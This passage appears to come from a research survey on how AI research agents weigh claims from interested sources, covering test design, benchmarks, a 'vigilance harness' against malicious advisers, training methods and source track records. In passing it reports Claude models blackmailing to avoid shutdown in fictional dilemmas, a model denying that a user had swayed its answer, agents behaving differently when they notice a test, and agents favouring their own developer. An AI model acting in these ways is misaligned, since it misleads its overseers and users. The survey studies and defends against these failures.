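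A test of only misleading company pages would give the last two agents the same score, and would score the agent that distrusts companies well above the one that believes most things. In the full design, a difference in c between the two kinds of source shows how much the agent's readiness to believe a claim depends on the source. A difference in d′ suggests that the agent checks one kind more carefully.

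Crossing the factors also shows whether they interact. For example, an agent might discount company funding only when the trial is small, which would be more sensible than discounting every company trial equally. In a study of Dutch psychiatrists, Tijdink and colleagues looked for an interaction between funding and whether the result was positive, and found none.

With 50 stories in eight versions each, an agent would see 100 true and 100 false claims from each kind of source, which is only enough to detect large differences in d′. Two hundred stories would be better. Each run should show the agent only one version of each story, because seeing two would reveal what the researchers had changed.

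### When no record can settle the claim

In the design above, a source's incentive is unrelated to whether its claim is true, so an agent that can reach the decisive records has no reason to care who published the page. Outside the test, interested sources probably overstate more often, and a decisive record may not exist. An agent can then reasonably discount a company's unverifiable claim, but the crossed test would count this as bias.

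A second set of stories should therefore leave out the decisive records and make claims true about as often as they are in practice. The agent gives a probability for each claim, and the researchers average the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so a lower score is better. Suppose 60 per cent of the company claims are true. An agent that always gives 60 per cent would score 0.24. A trusting agent that always gives 95 per cent would score 0.36, and a distrustful one that always gives 10 per cent would do worse, at 0.49.

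This also fills a gap left by the rational-model benchmark, which has no correct answers to score against.

### Replays and live searches

An agent that reacts to a funding line may also change its next search, and then the two versions of a run are no longer comparable. Song and colleagues avoided this by replaying complete saved runs with only the source names changed or hidden. The user's request, the searches and the agent's earlier messages stayed the same, and the agent made no new searches.

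A replay isolates the effect of the name on the agent's choice, but it also prevents the agent from looking for the registry entry or an independent trial, as it should when it notices that a source has a stake in the claim. Researchers should therefore also let the agent search freely in a closed collection of documents and record which pages it opens in each version. An agent that opens the trial's results only when a company published the claim is checking selectively, even if its conclusions are right.

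### Scoring the report and the reasoning

The researchers should base the main score on the report, because that is what the user reads. For each claim, they should record whether the report presents it as true, false or uncertain, and whether it mentions the source's interest in the claim.

Hedging complicates the scoring. An agent that writes "The spray may shorten colds" accepts the claim if the records prove it, but exaggerates if they contradict it. Basta and colleagues counted only full agreement as giving in, then repeated the analysis with partial agreement included, which changed d′ by at most 0.09. How hedges are counted could matter more for a report, which contains more of them than a multiple-choice answer does. If the agent gives a probability for each claim after finishing the report, researchers can also calculate how often a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability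 than a randomly chosen false one. This measure needs no cut-off between accepting and rejecting, and it is 50 per cent for guessing and about 77 per cent for an agent with a d′ of 1.03.

The agent's stated reasoning can help explain a score. An agent may accept a false claim because it never found the record that contradicts it, or because it found the record and trusted the page anyway. A designer would fix these two failures in different ways.

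But an agent's stated reasons aren't reliable evidence of what influenced it. Basta and colleagues asked each model that had given in whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models usually said it had, but Ministral 8B denied it in 30 per cent of the cases where it had abandoned a right answer after a user disagreed, repeated an answer or claimed expertise. If an agent's conclusion consistently changes with the funding line, the funding line influenced it, whatever reason the agent gives.

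### Where the right answers come from

Trial registries can supply the answers for some real claims. If a press release says that a drug met its main goal, the planned outcome and posted results usually show whether it did. The test should ask about the trial's result rather than whether the drug works, because even a well-run trial can be wrong by chance.

Software can help build the answer key, but a person should check it. Vowels and Cummins made a system that links each judgement to a passage, which makes checking faster.

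Later replications come closer to showing whether a finding is true, but they can also be wrong. Suppose researchers repeat 100 studies, half of which found a real effect, and each repeat has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. About 58 repeats will fail, including about 10 of studies that found real effects. An answer key that marked every finding that failed to replicate as false would be wrong about one in six of them. Large replications, or several of the same study, would reduce this error.

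Researchers who invent a collection of documents decide what is true in it, but they have to make sure that no incidental detail reveals the answer. *DRNoise* gives every document a neutral code for a name, so an agent can't identify the false summary from its name. The main drawback is that invented documents are tidier than real ones. Real disclosures may be in a footnote or a separate file, or may be missing, and an agent that does well when every page has a clear funding line may do much worse on the web.

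The best plan is probably to use invented stories to find out what changes an agent's conclusions, and a smaller set of real trials to see whether the same things change its conclusions with ordinary documents.

### Answers the agent already knows or can find

Real cases create another problem. As with the antidepressant trials, a model may simply remember the answer from its training.

An agent may also find the answer key online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. On MedMCQA, one of the older benchmarks, the agent's searches turned up answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. For 60 of 100 questions sampled from another benchmark, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. The effect on overall scores was smaller, at up to 4 per cent.

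Wang and colleagues recommend closed search environments, full records of each search, and private or newly generated questions. A test of vigilance should also exclude later commentary from the collection. Otherwise, the agent might find an article explaining that a company misreported its trial, and the test would measure its ability to find the article rather than its vigilance.

Editing a real paper is a useful compromise. Windisch reversed the results in cancer abstracts to test whether models relied on the text or on their memory. Researchers could change the funder in the same way. They should keep the edited papers private, because a false funding statement about a real company could do harm if it spread.

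### Agents that notice the test

An agent may behave more carefully if it recognises a test. A prominent funding line on every page in the collection would be a strong clue, as would a drug company that appears nowhere else. The request should look like ordinary work, such as "Summarise the evidence on treatments for colds", and the test claim should be one of several the agent needs to assess. Some pages should have no disclosure, and many tasks should contain no planted claim.

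Researchers can also measure how much it matters whether an agent notices the test by repeating some tasks with an added sentence saying that they test how it handles interested sources. If the sentence changes the results substantially, an agent that recognised the test without being told would probably get a misleading score. If the results change very little, the agent either ignores the information or had already guessed it. The agent's working notes might show which, but an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

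### Errors by AI judges

A test with thousands of long reports needs an AI judge, and AI judges make mistakes. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared its judge's ratings with people's on two tasks. The correlation between them was 0.72 for how confident an answer sounded and only 0.62 for whether a source supported a statement.

Random mistakes by the judge make agents look less discerning than they are. An agent that accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 22 per cent of false ones has a d′ of 2.05. If the judge gets one verdict in ten the wrong way round, the rates appear to be 82 and 28 per cent, and d′ appears to be 1.51.

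Mistakes that depend on the source are worse, because they can make the agent look biased when it isn't. A judge might read "the manufacturer reports a one-day improvement" as an expression of doubt. If the judge marked a fifth of the company claims that the agent had accepted as rejected for this reason, the agent's c for companies would appear to be 0.17 instead of −0.25, and the agent would seem to distrust companies because it had named its sources.

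To prevent this, the researchers can replace the names of companies and institutions with neutral labels before the judge reads the report. The judge should only classify what the report says about each claim, and ordinary software can compare those classifications with the answer key. People should check a sample for each kind of source, since an average error rate could hide a higher rate for one kind.

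Simple outcomes are also easier to judge than reasons. In Basta and colleagues' experiment, three people coding the same replies agreed closely on whether a model had given in (a kappa of 0.91), but only moderately on whether its explanation credited the user (0.47). Researchers cannot show that an AI judge is accurate on a question that people answer so inconsistently, so scores for stated reasoning should count for less.

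### What current benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks for research agents score a report's quality and check whether its citations support its claims. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) describes several, including DeepResearch Bench, which scores reports against criteria written for each task and measures citation accuracy separately. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 tasks and 101 scoring items. It also checks claims without their own citation by tracing them to sources cited earlier in the report.

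Yu and colleagues want a report to be grounded in its sources, consistent across them and complete. These are useful checks, but an agent can pass them by repeating a press release accurately. A report claiming that cocoa flavanols reduce cardiovascular deaths could do well on the first two, because that claim appears on most of the cocoa pages.

Some benchmarks grade sources, but not by what their publishers stand to gain. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) counts the share of citations to low-trust websites. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assigns each source behind its reference answers to one of four levels, with company filings and other official disclosures at the top, above independent research and the news. This ranking suits the benchmark's questions, such as a car maker's profit per vehicle, because the company has the figures and may face penalties for misreporting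 them. It would be a poor guide to whether the company's cars are safer than a rival's.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tests a related skill. It plants traps in the documents for 70 business tasks, such as tables with inconsistent units and footnotes that contradict the main text. The three agents tested produced acceptable work only 13 to 16 per cent of the time. But the planted mistakes imitate honest errors, and nobody gains if the agent believes them.

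*DeepTRACE* counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided if it doesn't include points for and against. By this measure, 55 per cent of GPT-5 Deep Research's answers were one-sided, as were 95 per cent of those from Microsoft's Copilot. But a balanced answer can still show poor judgement. If a manufacturer paid consultants to cast doubt on the evidence that a chemical causes cancer, an agent that repeated those doubts beside the evidence would still count as balanced.

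Another benchmark, Search Shapes Conclusions, compares the evidence an agent reads with the evidence in a fixed pool of documents. This can show whether the agent read selectively, but not whether the pool itself is biased because unfavourable trials are missing.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage cited and the reliability of the source. Existing benchmarks would still be a good starting point. Xie and colleagues already record every source behind their answers, and could add a field for who gains if readers believe it. It would take more work to write matched versions of the documents, so that honest companies and misleading universities appear as often as misleading companies and honest universities.

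## Improving agents through prompts, separate evaluation and training

A designer can use a fair test to choose among ways of improving an agent. A prompt changes only the agent's instructions. Separate evaluation changes what the model sees when it judges a claim, training changes the model itself, and a track record gives the model new information about the source.

| Option | Cost | Main evidence |
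|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few sentences per task | Many experiments, including some on research agents |
| Separate evaluation | Several model calls for each claim | Experiments in which agents receive advice |
| Training | Data, computing time and access to the model's weights | Mostly open models answering quiz questions |
| Track record | From cents to hundreds of dollars per source | Simple experiments and design proposals |

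### Prompts

Prompts work with any model and are easy to change, but the results in earlier sections were mixed. Asking models to check for spin before giving a verdict reduced the effect of spin, and adding a sentence about incentives made their ratings of adverts more consistent. But telling models to change an answer only for good evidence mostly made them accept less.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tried several prompts on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. They asked each model for a number, such as the percentage of Americans who viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that a named news site had given a figure that was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in expert ratings of their reliability.

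With no special prompt, the models changed their answers about as much for an unreliable site as for a reliable one. A site's popularity affected them roughly twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were weak. Larger and newer models were better at moving their answers towards the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites. Asking a model to rate the site's reliability before answering again was one of the prompts that helped.

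However, the researchers assigned figures to sites at random, so a site's reliability was unrelated to whether its figure was right, and a model could ignore the site's name without losing accuracy. The experiment tests whether models follow a sensible principle, which most of the 299 users in an accompanying survey endorsed, but it doesn't show that following the principle would have improved the answers.

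### Agents with good and bad advisers

*Under the Influence*, by Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, compares a prompt with a larger change to the agent's design. In its October 2026 version, six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, worked on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among real websites, some of which carried viruses; picking the best of several second-hand listings without falling for a scam; and choosing which of four code changes would fix a security hole.

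Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent advice that argued for or against it. For example, when the item was a 1969 Camaro, the malicious adviser praised a convertible at half the price of the other cars, and the helpful one warned that the price was suspiciously low.

Without advice, the agents succeeded in 71.2 per cent of tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91.1 per cent, and malicious advice cut it to 30.6 per cent. Being good at a task gave little protection, since success without advice was only weakly correlated with success under malicious advice (0.28, which could easily be due to chance).

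The researchers then asked the models to rate each advised action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54, and all six models rated the helpful advice higher. The models could usually tell good steps from bad ones when asked, but did not use this ability enough when choosing what to do. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training models to please users has made them too trusting, though they did not test this explanation.

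*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar gap with written evidence. Six models reliably detected fabricated statistics, such as an impossibly narrow confidence interval, when they saw the statistics alone, but treated the same kind of statistic as valid when they had to combine several sources that disagreed. An agent might therefore judge a document better by evaluating it alone before combining it with other sources.

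### The vigilance harness step by step

Robinson and colleagues built this separation into a "vigilance harness", a program that sends the model three questions in separate conversations and combines the answers with a formula.

1. **Extract the advice.** The model reads the adviser's message and reduces it to an action, such as "choose listing C".
2. **Value the action.** In a new conversation, the model sees the action but not the adviser's argument for it, and gives it a value, *v*, between −1 and 1.
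3. **Form an independent plan.** In another new conversation, the model chooses an action without seeing the advice or its value.
4. **Update trust.** The harness raises or lowers λ, its trust in the adviser, which starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. **Choose.** If the advised action and the independent one differ, the harness follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ, the agent's own competence. The researchers set τ to roughly the model's success rate without advice.

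For the fourth step, the harness first uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the adviser is helpful:

P(helpful) = (1 + *v*)λ ÷ [(1 + *v*)λ + (1 − *v*)(1 − λ)]

It then moves λ part of the way towards that probability:

new λ = λ + α × |*v*| × [P(helpful) − λ]

The step size, α, was 0.5 in the experiments. Multiplying by |*v*| means that a suggestion the model considers neutral hardly changes its trust.

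Suppose τ is 0.7 and the model values each of the adviser's suggestions at 0.6.

| Suggestion | λ before | P(helpful) | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The harness keeps to its own plan for the first two suggestions and follows the adviser on the third, when λ passes 0.7. A single suggestion valued at 0.9 would be just enough to make the harness follow the adviser.

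In this design, the value of the current suggestion affects the choice only through λ, so the harness can follow bad advice from a trusted adviser. After five suggestions valued at 0.6, λ is 0.83. If the sixth is valued at −0.6, λ falls only to 0.75, and the harness follows advice that the model has just rated as harmful. A designer could prevent this by adding a rule that the agent never takes an action with a negative value.

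### What the harness gains and loses

The researchers compared the harness with a warning prompt, which said that advice could be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if the agent believed it was correct. Under malicious advice, the harness raised success by 36.4 points, and the warning raised it by 18.1. Under helpful advice, the harness lowered success by 17.2 points, and the warning lowered it by 15.6.

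The table shows the resulting success rates. The last column assumes that half of all advisers are malicious, and the bottom row is the agents' success rate without advice.

| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Warning prompt | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% | 70% |
| Ignoring every adviser | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The harness is clearly better than the warning here, but no better than ignoring every adviser. On these averages, it would beat ignoring them all only if more than about 61 per cent were helpful, and above about 68 per cent an agent with no protection would do better still. The harness is therefore the best choice only within a narrow range, though these thresholds are rough because there were only 24 tasks.

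Robinson and colleagues attribute the loss under helpful advice to the agents' high competence. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time has little to gain from an adviser, so a high τ makes the harness cautious. But lowering τ is risky. When they set it to 0.2 for the same agents, success under malicious advice fell to 1.4 per cent.

The harness also depends on how accurately the model evaluates its options. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models often failed to recognise bad moves, and the warning prompt worked better than the harness against malicious advice. In the code tasks, the warning added only 0.8 points, while the harness added 22.5.

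The harness uses more output tokens per action than the warning, so it costs more to run. But it also records the values, so a user can see why the agent followed or ignored a suggestion.

### From advice to documents

An agent could treat a press release as advice about what to believe. In the cocoa example, it would first reduce the hospital's release to a plain claim, such as "cocoa extract lowered cardiovascular deaths by 27 per cent in one trial". In a second query, it would read this claim alongside the trial's methods and results, without the headline or the word "promise", and could see that the figure comes from one of 14 secondary outcomes. In a third query, it would answer the user's question from the paper and the registry entry alone.

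In the shopping task, the model can value an action by looking at the listings. But without a trial's results, the second query can judge only whether a claim about a drug sounds plausible, so a research agent would have to find the trial records before using the harness.

Competence is also harder to set. People use research agents for questions they can't answer themselves, and the model may know little about a new product. An accurate τ would then be low, and in the experiment a low τ let malicious advisers through. When neither the agent's knowledge nor the available records can settle a claim, the agent should attribute it to the source, as it would a claim it can't trace.

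Trust could rise for the wrong reason as well. Every figure on the Mars page is correct, so a harness that valued each figure separately would raise its trust in Mars with each one and miss the slant in the selection. The harness should instead value the overall conclusion a reader would draw from the page. It should also keep a separate λ for each subject and change λ only once for several copies of the same press release.

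Running three queries for each of 100 claims would take 300 queries, so a designer might use the harness only for the claims that the answer depends on. The extraction query also needs checking, because it still reads the original text and could drop a caveat before the other queries start.

### Training models to resist and to accept

Training could reduce the need for separate queries by teaching the model to weigh claims well. But a model that learns only to resist misleading claims may also reject correct ones.

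Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models debate trivia questions and recorded which replies led to correct answers later in the conversation. They then trained other models on pairs of better and worse replies. Some versions learned only from cases where the model should have kept its answer, some only from cases where it should have changed it, and some from an equal mix of both.

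Half of their test consisted of attempts to talk a model out of a right answer, and the other half of attempts to correct a wrong one. The table shows accuracy for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B.

| Training | Should keep its answer | Should change its answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Resist only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Accept only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Balanced | 80% | 69% | 75% |

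A separate test measured only how often models adopted misinformation. Resist-only training cut the rate from 61 to 15 per cent, and balanced training cut it to 23 per cent. A designer with only that test would have picked the resist-only model, which was the worst in the table. In some training runs, that model had stopped answering questions.

The researchers also examined what led a smaller model to change its answer after balanced training. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice 96 per cent of the time, while the other debater's apparent confidence made no significant difference. Relying on plausibility works well for trivia, where plausible answers tend to be right, but is less helpful for research, where a promotional claim may be highly plausible and a genuine discovery may not be.

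*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that uses written hints instead of debate. The researchers gave models 1,000 questions in four versions: with no hint, a wrong hint, a right hint or irrelevant text. The hints imitated sources such as search results, lecture notes and answer keys. A wrong hint lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 96 to 86 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8's from 96 to 85 per cent, so capable models still have this weakness to some degree.

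The researchers then compared several remedies on two small models. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Remedy | No hint | Wrong hint | Right hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% |
| Warning prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% |
| Training on wrong hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% |
| Training on all four versions | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% |

After training on wrong hints only, the model did worse with a right hint than with none, because it had learned to reject hints in general. Balanced training avoided this and made the model almost as resistant to wrong hints.

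The warning prompt also did surprisingly well on the other model, Qwen3-4B, raising accuracy with wrong hints from 62.5 to 80.2 per cent, compared with 80.7 for balanced training. Training preserved accuracy slightly better in the other three versions, but a designer could reasonably try the warning sentence first.

Balanced training also carried over to three other sets of questions. But Sun and colleagues trained on problems that the model could solve without a hint, and rewarded the same correct answer whatever the hint said. A research agent opens a document because it lacks the answer, so it has to learn which new information to accept, and this training doesn't directly teach that.

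### Learning which sources to believe

A model may pick up some of this from ordinary text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that gave famous people new names, for example that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which stood for its source. The training text also included questions and answers that used the new names. The answers fitted the statements from one source (xyz was a queen) but not those from the other.

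In a second stage, the model saw new statements from both sources, with no questions or answers to show which were true. It later answered questions about the new names more accurately when the statement had come from the reliable source. Without being told, it had learned which source was reliable from how well each one's earlier statements fitted the rest of the text.

If this happens with real text, a model that reads many press releases alongside the trial results they describe might absorb claims from new press releases less readily. But the effect was small, and the researchers showed it only on artificial data. When the source correctly indicated accuracy 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on the source than on whether a particular statement fitted the answers, much as a reader might wrongly trust a famous journal over the numbers in a paper.

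Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common but false material, such as conspiracy theories, could seem reliable because so much other text supports it. A company might exploit this effect to gain credibility by paying for thousands of articles that agree with one another.

Another approach, credibility-aware generation, applies when the model reads documents to answer a question. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) proposes teaching models to consider each document's credibility. According to *CrEst* (2025), a successor, hand-written credibility labels can improve performance significantly. To avoid the need for manual labelling, *CrEst* estimates credibility automatically from how closely the documents agree in meaning.

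This could work badly on the cocoa pages unless the agent first grouped those that depend on the same press release, because their agreement might make the paper's null result look like the outlier.

### Rewards from outcomes

A designer could instead reward an agent for reaching correct conclusions and let it work out whom to trust. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this with two small models, which answered maths and coding questions after seeing the answers of two other AI agents. Five earlier rounds showed that one of those agents had always been right and the other always wrong.

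The researchers rewarded the models for correct answers, then reversed the agents' roles, so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong. When Qwen 2.5-3B could see the agents' reasoning, its accuracy on maths fell only from 86.5 to 81.1 per cent, whereas a model that relied on the record should have failed badly. It had learned to compare the current answers and hardly used the record.

Zhou and colleagues treat this as a failure, though in this case ignoring the record led to more correct answers. The more worrying result is that accuracy fell to 48.7 per cent when both agents were wrong. The model was choosing between the answers it was given without checking them thoroughly.

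To make models use the record, the researchers hid the current question while the model summarised how reliable each agent had been. The model then received its summary with the question and the new answers. Even without training, this raised Qwen's accuracy on the maths questions from 56.7 to 67.6 per cent. The researchers also added a separate reward for naming the more reliable agent. A research agent could likewise write its note on a publisher's past accuracy before it opens the publisher's new page.

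For real documents, the reward could be based on events after publication. The agent would read a press release as originally published, give a probability that a larger trial would confirm the claim, and receive a penalty equal to the squared error once the result was known. As in the test described earlier, this scoring would penalise cynicism as well as credulity.

No one seems to have trained a research agent this way. New trials take years, and the results of old ones may already be in a model's training data. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, suggests a partial solution. Researchers could train models only on text from before a fixed date, then test forecasting methods on questions whose answers aren't in that text. The examples would still need to include honest companies and misleading universities, because rewards can teach a model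 to judge a source by its name.

### Training on cases like the test

A trained agent can also improve on a test without improving elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from behaving badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas cut the rate of bad behaviour on the test but did not improve the model's scores on separate audits.

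Training worked better when the researchers used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens (words and word fragments) of this advice produced the same test result as training on 85 million tokens from dilemmas resembling the test, and the model also did better on an audit. In related experiments, replies that explained the reasons for good behaviour were more effective than replies that only showed it.

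Blackmail and spin are very different problems, so the same method may not work for research agents. But an agent trained on hundreds of invented press releases with a hidden flaw could easily learn to find only that flaw. A designer could also train it on conversations in which it explains to a user what a funder stands to gain and which record would settle the matter. Either way, the final test should use kinds of documents and incentives that the training didn't include.

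### Track records of sources

Instead of learning from rewards, an agent could look up how often a source has been right. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a tool for this, which it calls reliability tracking. The tool would:

1. collect a person's or organisation's past public statements
2. pick out dated claims and sort them into facts, predictions and promises
3. check facts against primary sources, predictions against what happened, and promises against what the source did
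4. calculate a score for each kind of claim and let users inspect the evidence.

In late 2025, Forethought estimated that assessing one track record might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how many claims the tool checks and how thoroughly. This is expensive for a single question but cheap if thousands of readers share the result. Early prototypes exist, but the figures were not measured on a working service.

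The score has to be specific to the kind of claim. Suppose a company makes 90 claims about prices and release dates, all correct, and 10 about how well its products perform, of which 4 are correct. Its overall score is 94 per cent, but an agent reading the company's next benchmark needs its score on performance, which is 40 per cent. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how far models carry trust from one subject to another, also describes this variation between kinds of claim as a core limitation of global source ratings.

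Asking a model for its opinion of a source takes less work than checking the source's claims, but is riskier. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sites. The models identified 85 to 97 per cent of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but they tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable and centrist or left-leaning ones as reliable. An agent that used such ratings would bring a political preference into its research while appearing to judge only reliability.

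Once a track record affects what people believe, sources have a reason to manipulate it. Forethought suggests remedies for the first three tactics in this table.

| What a source might do | What the tracker or agent could do |
|---|---|
| Make only safe, boring claims | Record who makes interesting claims as well as who is right |
| Delete claims that turn out wrong | Keep dated copies and count deletions |
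| Write too vaguely to be proved wrong | Average the score over the plausible meanings |
| Start again under a new name | Look up the owner, and treat a missing record as unknown |
| Build a good record, then mislead on something important | Check important claims whatever the record |
| Imitate a trusted outlet | Confirm that the outlet published the page |

The last tactic could work on models as well as people. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process images associate news brands with different levels of credibility, and describes how someone could use a brand to make content seem more or less believable. The weakness in the vigilance harness also helps sources that first earn trust. Sources do not need to plan this. For example, a company may be scrupulous about its accounts for years and still exaggerate its most important product.

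Relying on track records could also penalize honest sources. A laboratory that makes bold predictions will be wrong more often than one that predicts the obvious, and a new research group has no record at all. An agent should therefore use track records, like incentives, to help decide how much checking a claim needs.

### Checking the agent's own loyalties

Forethought also proposes "epistemic virtue evaluations" for AI systems themselves. These tests would cover calibration, clarity and resistance to flattery, among other things. A system would lose marks for hedging so heavily that readers couldn't tell what it was claiming.

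One of these tests measures whether an agent favours the company that made it, an interest that earlier sections have hardly discussed. The test swaps the names of organisations in otherwise identical scenarios. For example, researchers could give an OpenAI agent a safety report about an OpenAI model, then the same report with OpenAI's name replaced by Anthropic's. If the agent found more faults in the second version, its developer's interest would be affecting its research.

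Developers could train their systems to pass a published test of this kind, and the experiments with Claude suggest that such training might fix little else. Forethought recommends changing the evaluation methods from time to time. It also suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives could focus on public evaluation, which may cost less than building the tools.

A reliability tracker needs similar scrutiny. Forethought warns that someone with an agenda could present a tool as neutral, or that a mediocre tool could win users early and keep them by recommending itself over its rivals. It therefore argues for open systems that outsiders can audit. If a tracker gives a company a low score, both the company and its critics should be able to see which claims the tracker marked as false and on what evidence.
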